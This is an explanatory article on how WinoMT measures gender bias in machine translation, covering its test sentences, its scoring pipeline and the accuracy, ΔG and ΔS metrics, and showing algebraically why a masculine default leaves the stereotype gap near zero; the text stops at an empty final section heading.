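# The accuracy gap between pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences in machine translation, and why a masculine default can bring it near zero

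## Gender in translation and the sentences used to test it

Machine translation shows gender bias when it systematically presents people as men or as women for reasons other than the content of the source text. The bias is easiest to see in translation from English, where few nouns show a person's gender, into languages such as Spanish, Italian and German, where most do. Since 2019, researchers have measured it largely with short English sentences about people at work. A standard measurement compares how often a system gets the gender right when the person fits the occupation's stereotype (a male doctor, a female nurse) and when the person goes against it (a female doctor, a male nurse).

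### Why "doctor" needs a gender in Spanish

In a language with grammatical gender, every noun belongs to a class, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms agree with it. The class is more or less arbitrary for nouns like "table" and "bridge", but usually not for nouns that refer to people. According to *FairTranslate* (2025), an English–French dataset, gender in French links the words of a sentence through agreement and, in nouns for people, including job titles, also conveys the person's gender. The English word "nurse" can refer to anyone, but a French writer has to choose *infirmier* for a man, *infirmière* for a woman, or a newer inclusive spelling such as *infirmier.ière*. German has the same choice between *Arzt* and *Ärztin* for a doctor.

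English marks gender mostly in its pronouns. *Translate With Care* (2025) contrasts it with Finnish and Turkish, which each use a single pronoun (*hän* and *o*, respectively) for both "he" and "she". An English sentence can therefore give the gender a Spanish translation needs, but in a pronoun rather than in the word that Spanish must mark for gender.

Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, illustrate this with the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." Here "her" is the doctor. Grammar alone rules out the nurse, since a nurse who helped the nurse would be helping "herself". A correct Spanish translation is:

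*La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento.*

A wrong one is:

*El doctor le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento.*

The two versions differ in an article and a word ending. The English "her" has become *le*, which has the same form for a man and a woman, so nothing else in the Spanish sentence reveals the doctor's gender. A reader of the second version therefore cannot tell that the doctor is a woman in the English sentence. The English doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so *la enfermera* is an acceptable guess, as *el enfermero* would be.

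The gender cue, here "her", is the word in the source sentence that determines the gender of the person named by occupation. Target languages show gender in different places. In Spanish, *el periodista* and *la periodista* (journalist) differ only in the article, and the French *l'artiste* (artist) shows no gender. Stanovsky and colleagues also point to occupation words without a feminine form, such as *sastre* (tailor) in Spanish and *soldat* (soldier) in French.

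### Two ways to get it wrong

A system that writes *el doctor* for a woman may have done so for either of two reasons. It may have followed the stereotype of the occupation: most doctors in its training text were men, so this one becomes a man. Or it may have a masculine default, a tendency to choose the masculine form whatever the occupation or the cue. For a female doctor the two produce the same words. They come apart only with other people in other jobs, as this comparison of three imaginary systems shows:

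| Person in the English sentence | Follows the cue | Follows the stereotype | Always masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, "she" | la doctora | el doctor | el doctor |
| Doctor, "he" | el doctor | el doctor | el doctor |
| Nurse, "she" | la enfermera | la enfermera | el enfermero |
| Nurse, "he" | el enfermero | la enfermera | el enfermero |

Translating by stereotype misrepresents both men and women whose gender is the minority in their job, whereas defaulting to the masculine misrepresents only women, but in every occupation, including those where nearly all the staff are women.

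Real systems mix the two. When Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, gave ChatGPT a sentence about a housekeeper who is "he", the Italian came back with the feminine *la governante*. A masculine default cannot explain that error; the stereotype can. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, got the same noun for a male housekeeper in September 2025, together with the masculine *il contadino* for a farmer who is "she", an error that fits either explanation. The housekeeper was still *la governante* in July 2026, for "he" and "she" alike, in an example from Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*. (Italian makes this case harder than most: *il governante* normally means a ruler, so a good translation needs another noun.)

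Manna and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of harm from such errors. Translations that repeat traditional gender roles cause representational harm, and the systematic under-representation of women in male-dominated professions causes allocational harm.

When the source does not indicate a person's gender, a masculine translation is not necessarily a mistake. Spanish and French writers have long used the masculine in such cases, though whether this is a good convention is debatable. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translation, reports that two language models resolved these cases as masculine far more often than as feminine. The tests use source sentences that contain a gender cue, so a masculine form for a woman is a mistranslation.

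### Winogender and WinoBias

The test sentences come from coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In 2018, two groups independently published English test sets for gender bias in coreference software. Both sets follow the pattern of the Winograd schema, a sentence with one pronoun and two candidates for what it refers to. People easily pick the right candidate, but the software of the time often did not.

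*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of test sentences called Winogender. Each sentence mentions a person by occupation and one other participant. For example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, or "even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Each of the 60 occupations has two templates. The other participant is either specific ("the passenger") or just "someone", and the pronoun is feminine, masculine or "they", which makes 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences. To check that people find the sentences clear, Rudinger and colleagues showed each one to ten crowd workers. Of the 7,200 answers, 94.9% matched the intended one, and the majority was right on 718 of the 720 sentences.

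The three coreference systems in that paper already showed both tendencies. The pronouns they favored for each occupation correlated with the gender makeup of that occupation in the United States, as a stereotype would predict. But all three also linked masculine pronouns to the occupation more often than feminine ones overall. The oldest, a rule-based system, did so for 72% of masculine pronouns and 29% of feminine ones. Although women were 38.5% of American managers, none of the systems treated any manager as a woman.

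*WinoPron* (2024), a successor that corrects flaws in the set, balances the grammatical case of the pronouns. In its results, systems resolved accusative pronouns, such as the "her" in the doctor's sentence, less accurately than nominative or possessive ones.

Each sentence in WinoBias, a dataset from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018), mentions two people by occupation, drawn from a list of 40. The sentences are of two types. In the first, only knowledge of the world shows whom the pronoun refers to, as when a farmer knows an editor because "he" is really famous, an example quoted in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020). In the second, syntax is enough, as when an accountant meets a janitor and wishes "her" well. Zhao and colleagues expected software to do better on the second type because the structure gives it a further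 clue. The sentence about the doctor is closer to this type.

### How WinoMT joined them

Stanovsky and colleagues observed that a faithful translation into many languages requires much the same work as coreference resolution. A system has to connect "her" with "doctor", at least implicitly, before it can put the right ending on *doctora*. They combined the two English sets into one, called WinoMT. It needs no reference translations because the test checks only the gender of one noun in the output, so the same sentences work for any target language in which software can identify that gender. The first study used eight target languages: Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German.

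| Part of WinoMT | Masculine cue | Feminine cue | "They" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 240 | 240 | 240 | 720 |
| WinoBias | 1,582 | 1,586 | 0 | 3,168 |
| WinoMT | 1,822 | 1,826 | 240 | 3,888 |

The paper swaps the masculine and feminine totals in the last row, as its own columns show, and later papers have copied the error. This makes no practical difference. It matters more that the comparison between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences uses only the WinoBias part. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues, 2020) lists 1,584 sentences that go with the stereotype, 1,584 that go against it, and 720 with no such label, which is also the number of Winogender sentences.

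### The labels and the two matched sets

Zhao and colleagues labelled each of their 40 occupations stereotypically female if women held most of the jobs in the US Labor Department's 2017 statistics, and stereotypically male otherwise. The share of women ranged from 2% for carpenters to 95% for secretaries. It was 90% for nurses and 38% for physicians, the list's word for doctors. Both would get the same labels under the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 figures, in which women are 87.3% of registered nurses and 41.7% of the largest category of physicians.

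The pro-stereotypical set contains sentences whose gender cue matches the gender that holds most jobs in the occupation, and the anti-stereotypical set contains the same sentences with the opposite cue. Costa-jussà and colleagues give the example "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." Here "she" refers to the developer, and the sentence is anti-stereotypical because most developers are men. Replacing "she" with "he" makes it pro-stereotypical.

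Most librarians are women, so a sentence about a librarian is pro-stereotypical with "she" and anti-stereotypical with "he", the reverse of the developer example. Each set therefore contains both men and women, in nearly equal numbers. The pro-stereotypical set has male developers and female librarians, while the anti-stereotypical set has female developers and male librarians.

Classifying occupations as male or female by a 50% cutoff is crude. Editors, at 52% women, count as a female occupation and salespeople, at 48%, as a male one, although hardly anyone holds a strong stereotype about either. The statistics are also American, while the translations may be into Italian or Hebrew. They divide people into only men and women, a limit that Manna and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper, which uses the data.

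The share of women in a job may also differ from the associations a system has learned from text. Stanovsky and colleagues print a translation of a sentence in which a janitor dislikes a baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google Translate used the masculine *el panadero* for the baker but kept *ella* ("she") later in the sentence, so the Spanish seems to refer to some other woman. In the WinoBias statistics, 65% of bakers are women. Going by that figure, a system following the stereotype would have correctly produced *la panadera*, so the error looks like a masculine default. But if the system's training text mostly mentioned male bakers, it was following a stereotype that differs from the employment figures, and one sentence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

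### What the comparison is meant to show

The test uses two sets to hold nearly everything else constant. Both contain the same occupations and sentence structures, so a rare word or an awkward clause should hurt a system about equally on each. A system that follows the pronoun should do equally well on both sets, while one that follows the stereotype should do well on the pro-stereotypical set and badly on the anti-stereotypical one. The difference in accuracy is therefore supposed to measure how far the system relies on stereotypes, and Zhao and colleagues made equal accuracy the condition for passing WinoBias.

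That condition moved from coreference to translation unchanged, but the correct answer in these sentences depends on the pronoun's gender only in translation. Coreference software should link the pronoun to the same person whether it is "he" or "she", so it can ignore gender. Translation software that ignores the pronoun's gender will mistranslate many people, because the correct translation changes from *el doctor* to *la doctora* when "he" becomes "she".

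Even for coreference, Zhao and colleagues warned that their sentences can show that a system is biased but may not show that it is unbiased. Rudinger and colleagues similarly warned that their schemas have high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value, so they can reveal a bias but cannot prove that there is none.

A translation system that follows the pronoun will score the same on both sets. But a system that writes *el doctor* and *el enfermero* for everyone can also score about the same on both, because its output doesn't depend on the stereotype either. Equal scores therefore don't show that a system treats women and men fairly.

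## How a translation is scored for gender

The two accuracies come from a program that checks only one word in each translation. Stanovsky and colleagues published the program with the test sentences in 2019. Manna and colleagues still used the same steps and word-alignment software when they tested language models in March 2026.

### The doctor's sentence, step by step

According to the online tutorial *Assessing Representational Harm using WinoMT*, each line of the test file contains the gender of the cue, the position of the occupation word, the English sentence and the occupation. For "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", the gender is female and the occupation is "doctor". These labels come from the English coreference sets, so the program doesn't need to work out whom "her" refers to.

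The system under test first translates all the sentences. Suppose its Spanish version of this one begins with *La doctora*.

The program then has to find the Spanish word for "doctor". Since this could be *doctora* or *médica*, the program doesn't search for a fixed word but runs *fast_align*, a word aligner by Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith that estimates which words in a pair of sentences correspond. The aligner is unsupervised, meaning it learns from sentence pairs alone, without a dictionary or examples of correct alignments. In this case, the pairs are the test sentences and the system's own translations of them. The aligner outputs a list of paired word positions. Here it should pair the second English word with the second Spanish word, *doctora*.

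The program then determines the gender of that word. For most languages it uses a morphological analyser, software that identifies grammatical features such as number and gender. Stanovsky and colleagues used spaCy, a general language-processing library, for Spanish, French and Italian, and more specialised analysers for Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew and German. For Arabic, a simple rule was enough because the letter *ta marbuta* marks the feminine. Kappl uses the same method for translation from German in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), and explains that the analysis covers the article as well as the noun, so it can handle a word like *periodista*, which has the same form for both genders.

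Finally, the program compares the result with the label. *La doctora* matches the feminine cue, so the translation is correct. *El doctor* would be an error. If the program finds no gender, it records the output as unknown, which also counts as an error.

The nurse's gender doesn't affect the score, and neither does anything else in the translation, including clumsy or wrong wording. Google Translate's *el panadero* for the female baker counts as an error whatever pronoun follows. Researchers need a separate test set to measure general translation quality, because the usual automatic measures, such as BLEU, compare a translation with a human one, and WinoMT has no human translations.

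### How often the program is right

Both the alignment and the analysis of gender can be wrong. To measure how often, Stanovsky and colleagues sampled 100 translations for each system and target language and showed each one to two native speakers of that language. The annotators saw the whole sentence with the occupation marked and wrote down the person's gender, so the comparison catches mistakes in either step. The program's labels matched theirs 87% of the time on average, and more than 85% of the time for every system and language. The annotators agreed with each other on 90% of the labels, and some of their disagreements were due to incoherent translations.

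By that standard the program is nearly as reliable as a second human reader. But disagreement on about one label in eight is large compared with some of the differences researchers report between the pro- and anti-stereotypical sets. Mistakes that fall evenly on both sets can't create a difference between them, but the paper doesn't report the disagreement for each set separately.

Some of the mistakes occur only in certain languages. In Hebrew, the words for a male and a female baker are spelled the same unless the writer adds vowel marks. In French and Italian, the shortened article *l'* goes with nouns of either gender.

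Better tools for a particular language can remove much of this noise. Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, extended the test to Czech and Polish and found that the standard procedure gave no gender for 10–15% of the sentences. They listed the common translations of each occupation in every grammatical case, and used the analyser only when the lists didn't determine the gender. On 300 samples per language, the improved procedure matched the human labels 96.3% of the time in Czech and 98.8% in Polish.

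### Gender accuracy

The simplest score is gender accuracy, the share of test sentences in which the occupation word has the gender of the cue:

gender accuracy = correct translations ÷ test sentences

The overall accuracy in most papers covers all 3,888 sentences of WinoMT, including the 240 in which the pronoun is "they". These sentences lower the score because a Spanish or Italian translation will usually be masculine or feminine and so won't match the neutral label. For example, Manna and colleagues report that the language model Llama 2 was right for 80.8% of the masculine cues and 23.3% of the feminine ones, an average of about 52%, but that its overall accuracy was 48.9%. The overall figure can be that low only if nearly all the "they" sentences count as errors.

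As a result, a system that got every man and every woman right could score as little as 93.8%. One that chose between masculine and feminine by tossing a coin would score about 47%, not 50%. (For Czech and Polish, Kocmi and colleagues left the "they" sentences out, since occupation words in those languages have no neutral form.)

### The gender gap, ΔG

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors fall on men or on women. The gender gap, ΔG, compares the two using a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. For the masculine:

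precision = correct masculine translations ÷ all masculine translations

recall = correct masculine translations ÷ all sentences with a masculine cue

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The feminine F1 works the same way, and the gap is the difference:

ΔG = F1 (masculine) − F1 (feminine)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. A system that translated everyone as masculine would have perfect masculine recall, but it wouldn't get a high masculine F1 because about half of its masculine translations would be wrong.

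Consider an imaginary system that translates 100 sentences about men and 100 about women:

| Cue in the English sentence | Masculine translation | Feminine translation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 masculine | 90 | 10 |
| 100 feminine | 60 | 40 |

Of the system's 150 masculine translations, 90 are correct, so its masculine precision is 60%. Its masculine recall is 90%, which gives an F1 of 72.0. Its feminine precision is 80% (40 of 50) and its feminine recall is 40%, which gives an F1 of 53.3. ΔG, the masculine F1 minus the feminine F1, is therefore 18.7 points.

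A ΔG of about 20 can come from a system that gets the gender of most women wrong. For example, if a system gets 90% of the men right and 40% of the women, a user would notice a difference of 50 points. ΔG is much smaller because it compares F1 scores, and each woman translated as a man lowers masculine precision as well as feminine recall.

### The stereotype gap, ΔS

The stereotype gap, ΔS, is the difference between accuracy on the pro-stereotypical set and accuracy on the anti-stereotypical set, in percentage points:

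ΔS = accuracy (pro-stereotypical) − accuracy (anti-stereotypical)

If a system gets 80% of the pro-stereotypical sentences right and 54% of the anti-stereotypical ones, ΔS is 26. Saunders and Byrne (2020) write in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* that ΔG and ΔS should ideally both be close to zero, and that large negative values are as undesirable as large positive ones.

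Papers define ΔS in different ways. The 2019 paper itself describes it as a difference in F1 but gives no formula. This is ambiguous because an F1 score applies to one gender and each set contains both. One could average the masculine and feminine scores within each set, or pool the two genders before calculating precision and recall. If every translation receives a gender, the pooled F1 equals accuracy.

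Kappl found that the published code uses accuracy. This is consistent with Stanovsky and colleagues' instructions for the code, in which the user runs one script three times, on the full, pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets.

The results in the 2019 paper also suggest that ΔS is a difference in accuracy. Besides ΔS, the paper gives Google Translate's accuracy on each set, rounded to the nearest percent. In Spanish the two accuracies are 67% and 46%, a difference of 21 points, and the reported ΔS is 21.3. In Hebrew they are 76% and 38%, a difference of 38 points, and ΔS is 37.8. The other six languages also match within rounding. From here on, ΔS means the difference in accuracy.

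The same confusion appears in later papers. Kocmi and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2019 paper, describe ΔS as a difference in F1 in their text but as a difference in accuracy in the caption of their results table. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* (2020) defines ΔG by F1 and ΔS by accuracy, which matches the code. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) uses F1 for both, while *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2023) uses accuracy for both.

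This may be mostly a matter of wording for ΔS, if everyone ran the same script, but the choice changes ΔG a great deal. The imaginary system above has a ΔG of 18.7 by F1 and 50 by accuracy. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of speech translation systems, instead divides the difference in F1 by the masculine F1, which would give the same system a gap of 25.9%. Readers therefore need to check the formula before comparing gender gaps across papers.

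### What the first study found

In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems (Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Amazon Translate and SYSTRAN) and two academic ones. The academic systems covered one language each, French and German, and Amazon Translate did not support Ukrainian, so there are 33 results. These results apply only to the 2019 versions of the systems.

Many of the accuracies were poor. In Italian, Russian and Ukrainian every system scored below 43%, worse than coin tossing, which is possible because unknown outputs count as errors. German was the easiest language for three of the four commercial systems. ΔS was positive in all 33 cases, from 5.3 for SYSTRAN's Arabic to 47.3 for Amazon's Hebrew. Three of the results show how differently the measures can behave:

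| System and target language | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Google, French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |

Stanovsky and colleagues called ΔS perhaps the most telling of the three measures, and concluded from it that all the systems were "prone to translate based on gender stereotypes rather than more meaningful context". A clearly positive ΔS is good evidence for the first part of that conclusion, that the systems rely on stereotypes, because a system that ignored the occupation would have no reason to do better on one of the two matched sets.

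Stanovsky and colleagues also tried to counter the stereotypes by adding an adjective before the occupation in the English sentence, "handsome" for a man and "pretty" for a woman. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. In Spanish, for example, the baker changed from *el panadero* to *la panadera bonita*. They thought one bias was offsetting another, since "pretty" favors a feminine translation where the occupation favors a masculine one. But an adjective right next to the noun could equally help a system that makes people masculine by default, whatever their job, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The method is also impractical as a remedy, because someone has to know whom the pronoun refers to before adding the adjective.

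Ranking results by the size of ΔS can be misleading. According to the 2019 paper, higher values of ΔG and ΔS indicate stronger biases. By ΔS alone, SYSTRAN's Arabic was the least biased of the 33 results, and Microsoft's German was worse than all but three of the others, all Hebrew. But Microsoft's German had the smallest ΔG in the study, and SYSTRAN's Arabic had the largest. Microsoft's German was also the most accurate result.

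The Arabic ΔS of 5.3 more likely reflects a masculine default than random guessing. Both would give an accuracy close to the observed 47.0%. A system that made everyone masculine would be right on every sentence with a masculine cue and wrong on those with a feminine cue or "they". But random guessing would treat men and women alike and leave ΔG near zero. The Arabic ΔG is 49.4, which suggests that most of the women in the test were translated as men.

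The Arabic rule relies on a single feminine letter, which might partly explain why all four commercial systems had accuracies of 47–50% and a ΔG of at least 38 in Arabic. However, the rule can evidently detect feminine forms when a system produces them, since OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 83.3% accuracy when Kappl applied the same rule to translations from German.

A year after the first study, Saunders and Byrne pointed out that a model that produces male forms for most sentences, whatever the stereotype, will have a very low ΔS, because it gets about half of the pro-stereotypical sentences and about half of the anti-stereotypical ones right.

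## What subtracting the two accuracies measures

The definition of ΔS shows why Saunders and Byrne were right and what else the subtraction hides. The derivation below uses only the definitions of the scores, not any published analysis.

A minimal pair is two source sentences that are identical except for the gender cue, such as a sentence in which an analyst consults a librarian because "she" knows a lot about books, and the same sentence with "he". Each pair puts one sentence in the pro-stereotypical set (here the one with "she") and the other in the anti-stereotypical set, so we can work out what each pair adds to the difference between the two accuracies.

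Two assumptions keep the algebra short. The first is that half of the pairs are about male-stereotyped occupations and half about female-stereotyped ones. The second is that every translation is either masculine or feminine, with no unknown outputs. The WinoBias list from Zhao and colleagues fits the first assumption well, with 20 occupations of each kind, but the second is less realistic. From here on, "mechanic" stands for any male-stereotyped occupation and "nurse" for any female-stereotyped one.

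### Four things that can happen to a pair

A system can follow the cue in both sentences, as all three systems that Manna and colleagues tested in 2025 did with the librarian, writing *la bibliotecaria* for "she" and *il bibliotecario* for "he". It can also use a masculine noun in both, and none of the three wrote *la meccanica* for a mechanic who is "she". It can use a feminine noun in both, as ChatGPT did with *la governante* for the housekeeper. Or it can reverse the cue, using a feminine noun for "he" and a masculine one for "she", which random errors sometimes produce but no sensible strategy would.

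The effect on ΔS depends on the occupation, because "he" is the pro-stereotypical cue for a mechanic and the anti-stereotypical cue for a nurse:

| Outcome | Mechanic: pro / anti | Adds to ΔS | Nurse: pro / anti | Adds to ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | right / right | 0 | right / right | 0 |
| Stays masculine | right / wrong | +1 | wrong / right | −1 |
| Stays feminine | wrong / right | −1 | right / wrong | +1 |
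| Inverts the cue | wrong / wrong | 0 | wrong / wrong | 0 |

Adding up the pairs and dividing by their number gives:

ΔS = share of pairs stuck on the stereotyped gender − share of pairs stuck on the opposite gender

Suppose a system translates 100 pairs of sentences. In 30 pairs it uses the stereotyped gender for both sentences, in 10 it uses the opposite gender for both, and in 60 it follows the cue in each sentence. It gets 90 pro-stereotypical sentences right and 70 anti-stereotypical ones, so ΔS is 20. If it instead chose the gender opposite to the cue in those 60 pairs, the two accuracies would fall to 30% and 10%, and ΔS would still be 20.

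In a test set with 50 pairs of sentences about mechanics and 50 about nurses, each pair has one sentence about a man and one about a woman. A system that makes everyone masculine gets the male mechanics right and the female nurses wrong in the pro-stereotypical set, and the male nurses right and the female mechanics wrong in the anti-stereotypical set. Both accuracies are 50%, so the gap is zero. The 50 mechanic pairs, where only the pro-stereotypical sentence is right, cancel the 50 nurse pairs, where only the anti-stereotypical sentence is right.

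A ΔS of zero therefore means that the two kinds of stuck pair are equally common. ΔS is also zero when there are no stuck pairs, so you can't tell from a zero whether there are any.

Since only stuck pairs can affect ΔS, a system that follows the cue in most pairs can't have a large ΔS. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues reported that TowerPlus, a language model tuned for translation, got both sentences right in 87.0% of pairs from English into Spanish, so its ΔS for Spanish can't be more than 13 points in either direction. But a system can also have a small ΔS without following the cue in any pair.

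Coreference software, by contrast, should give the same answer for both sentences in a pair. But Rudinger and colleagues found that their rule-based system changed its answer in 68% of the pairs, the statistical one in 28% and the neural one in 13%.

### The same gap as a two-by-two table

ΔS can also be written in terms of the masculine rate, the share of a set of outputs in which the occupation word is masculine. Sorting the sentences by occupation type and pronoun gives four groups. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be their masculine rates:

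| | "he" | "she" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | *a* | *b* | (*a* + *b*)/2 |
| Nurse | *c* | *d* | (*c* + *d*)/2 |

The pro-stereotypical set consists of mechanics with "he", for whom a masculine noun is right, and nurses with "she", for whom a feminine noun is right. The anti-stereotypical set consists of the other two groups. So:

accuracy (pro-stereotypical) = (*a* + 1 − *d*)/2

accuracy (anti-stereotypical) = (1 − *b* + *c*)/2

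Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

ΔS = (*a* + *b*)/2 − (*c* + *d*)/2

ΔS is the masculine rate for male-stereotyped occupations minus the masculine rate for female-stereotyped ones, averaged over the two pronouns. It measures how much the occupation affects the gender of the translation and doesn't depend on how high the masculine rates are overall. If a system uses the masculine for 95% of mechanics and 95% of nurses, ΔS is zero, just as it would be at 50% and 50%.

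*Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reported results for all four groups on its own test set of short sentences that leave no doubt about who is meant, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" The standard English–Spanish model got 80.9% of the pro-stereotypical sentences right, but this average combined 88.2% for men in male-stereotyped occupations with 69.4% for women in female-stereotyped ones. The model was therefore less accurate for women even when they matched the stereotype, which the difference between the pro- and anti-stereotypical averages doesn't show.

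Results from Manna and colleagues (2025) can fill in the table for WinoMT. The figures below are masculine rates for mBART, a multilingual model, translating from English into Italian. They count every error as a noun of the wrong gender, although some errors were probably unknown outputs.

| Masculine rate (%) | "he" | "she" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-stereotyped occupations | 92.2 | 64.1 | 78.2 |
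| Female-stereotyped occupations | 71.9 | 39.0 | 55.5 |
| Average | 82.1 | 51.6 | 66.8 |

ΔS is the difference between the two row averages, 22.7 points, which agrees within rounding with the published accuracies of 76.6% and 54.0%. About two-thirds of the translations in the table were masculine, although half of the people were women. Nearly two in five women in female-stereotyped occupations were not translated as women, which neither a stereotype nor the pronoun would explain.

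### Recall and accuracy from the same table

The overall masculine rate, *m*, is the average of the four groups. It determines another score, the difference between masculine and feminine recall. Masculine recall, the accuracy on "he" sentences, is (*a* + *c*)/2, and feminine recall, the accuracy on "she" sentences, is 1 − (*b* + *d*)/2. Their difference is:

masculine recall − feminine recall = (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)/2 − 1 = 2*m* − 1

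For mBART, *m* is 66.8%, so the recall difference is 33.6 points. This difference equals the share of sentence pairs translated as masculine both times minus the share translated as feminine both times, whatever the occupation. ΔS counts the same pairs but reverses the sign for stereotypically female occupations such as nurse, so a masculine default raises the recall difference but cancels out of ΔS.

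In *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) proposed the recall difference, ΔR, as a separate measure because ΔG can mislead when the test includes sentences with "they". They imagined two models that are equally accurate for men and women. One translates every "they" as masculine, while the other translates half as masculine and half as feminine. The first model has the stronger masculine default, but its ΔG is lower because the extra masculine nouns reduce its masculine precision.

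If both models were perfect on "he" and "she", the first would have a ΔG of −6.2 on the full WinoMT set and the second almost exactly zero. ΔR would be zero for both because it ignores the "they" sentences. The two measures also differed for a real model, the English–German baseline that Choubey and colleagues trained, which had a ΔG of only 0.4 but a ΔR of 18.8.

Gender accuracy, the average over all four groups, can be rearranged in a similar way:

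accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × [(*a* + *c*)/2 − (*b* + *d*)/2]

The part in square brackets is the pronoun's average effect, which is how much the masculine rate rises when "she" becomes "he". For mBART it rises from 51.6% to 82.1%, an effect of 30.5 points. Adding half of that to 50% gives an accuracy of about 65.3%. A system whose output doesn't depend on the pronoun gets 50%, whether it translates everyone as masculine, follows the stereotype or chooses at random.

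When two sentences differ only in the pronoun's gender, the pronoun's average effect is the share of pairs whose translations follow the pronoun minus the share whose translations invert it. A stuck pair, where both translations use the same gender, contributes one right answer and one wrong one, so stuck pairs alone produce an accuracy of 50%.

The recall difference depends on the overall level of the masculine rates in the table, ΔS on the difference between the rows, and accuracy on the difference between the columns. The only feature these scores leave out is whether the pronoun matters more for one type of occupation. For mBART, the pronoun changed the masculine rate by 28.1 points in male-stereotyped occupations and 32.9 points in female-stereotyped ones.

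### Five imaginary translators

Five hypothetical translation programs each translate 50 sentence pairs about mechanics and 50 about nurses. The first always uses the pronoun's gender. The second makes everyone masculine, and the third makes everyone feminine. The fourth picks masculine or feminine at random for each sentence, with equal odds. The fifth makes every mechanic masculine and every nurse feminine.

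| Translator | Pro-stereotypical accuracy (%) | Anti-stereotypical accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Recall difference | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always masculine | 50 | 50 | 50 | +100 | 0 |
| Always feminine | 50 | 50 | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stereotyped | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | +100 |

The figures for the coin toss are long-run averages. In a single test of 100 pairs, its ΔS would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. With the 1,584 sentences in each WinoMT set, the standard deviation would be about 1.8 points.

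ΔS picks out the stereotyped translator and gives the other four the same score. The recall difference picks out the two that always use one gender but can't separate the faithful translator from the stereotyped one. Even if both gaps are zero, the translator may be faithful or may be tossing a coin. (A perverse program that inverted every cue would also have two gaps of zero, with an accuracy of 0%.)

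A system with perfect accuracy must be the faithful translator, but real systems are rarely perfect, and different kinds of mistakes can produce the same lower accuracy. A system that follows the cue in half of the mechanic pairs and half of the nurse pairs, and uses the masculine in all the others, has an accuracy of 75%. So does a system that follows the cue equally often but otherwise uses the stereotypical gender. The first has a recall difference of 50 and a ΔS of zero, while the second has a recall difference of zero and a ΔS of 50. Readers therefore need all three scores to tell what kind of mistakes a system makes.

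Some real systems come close to the always-masculine translator. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (Singh, 2023) tested translation from Hindi, where verbs and adjectives can show a person's gender, into English, where the pronoun has to show it. IndicTrans, an academic system, had an accuracy of 48.9%, a ΔS of −0.1 and a ΔG of 48.5. Amazon's system had 49.9%, −0.2 and 51.9. Singh calculated ΔS from F1 scores instead of accuracies, but a translator that makes everyone masculine gets zero either way. Choosing genders by coin toss could also produce these accuracies, but not such large ΔG values.

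Most systems fall between these extremes, and the three scores give a rough idea of the mixture. mBART's pronoun effect is 30.5%, its recall difference is 33.6% and its ΔS is 22.7%. Suppose a system treated those shares of pairs like the faithful, always-masculine and stereotyped translators, respectively, and chose either gender with equal probability for the remaining 13.2%. Its masculine rates would be within about 1.2 points of mBART's in all four groups. In this description, the masculine default accounts for more of the output than the stereotype does, but it contributes nothing to ΔS.

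The five-part mixture describes the model's translations, not its internal workings, and other mixtures would produce the same four rates. A system that chooses the gender in each sentence by coin toss has a masculine rate of 50% in each group. So does a system that ignores the pronoun and gives both sentences of a pair the same gender, masculine for half of the mechanics and half of the nurses. The first system gets both sentences right in a quarter of the pairs by chance, and the second never does. Telling them apart requires scoring the two sentences of each pair together, as minimal pair accuracy (MPA) does.

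### Two limits on the size of the gap

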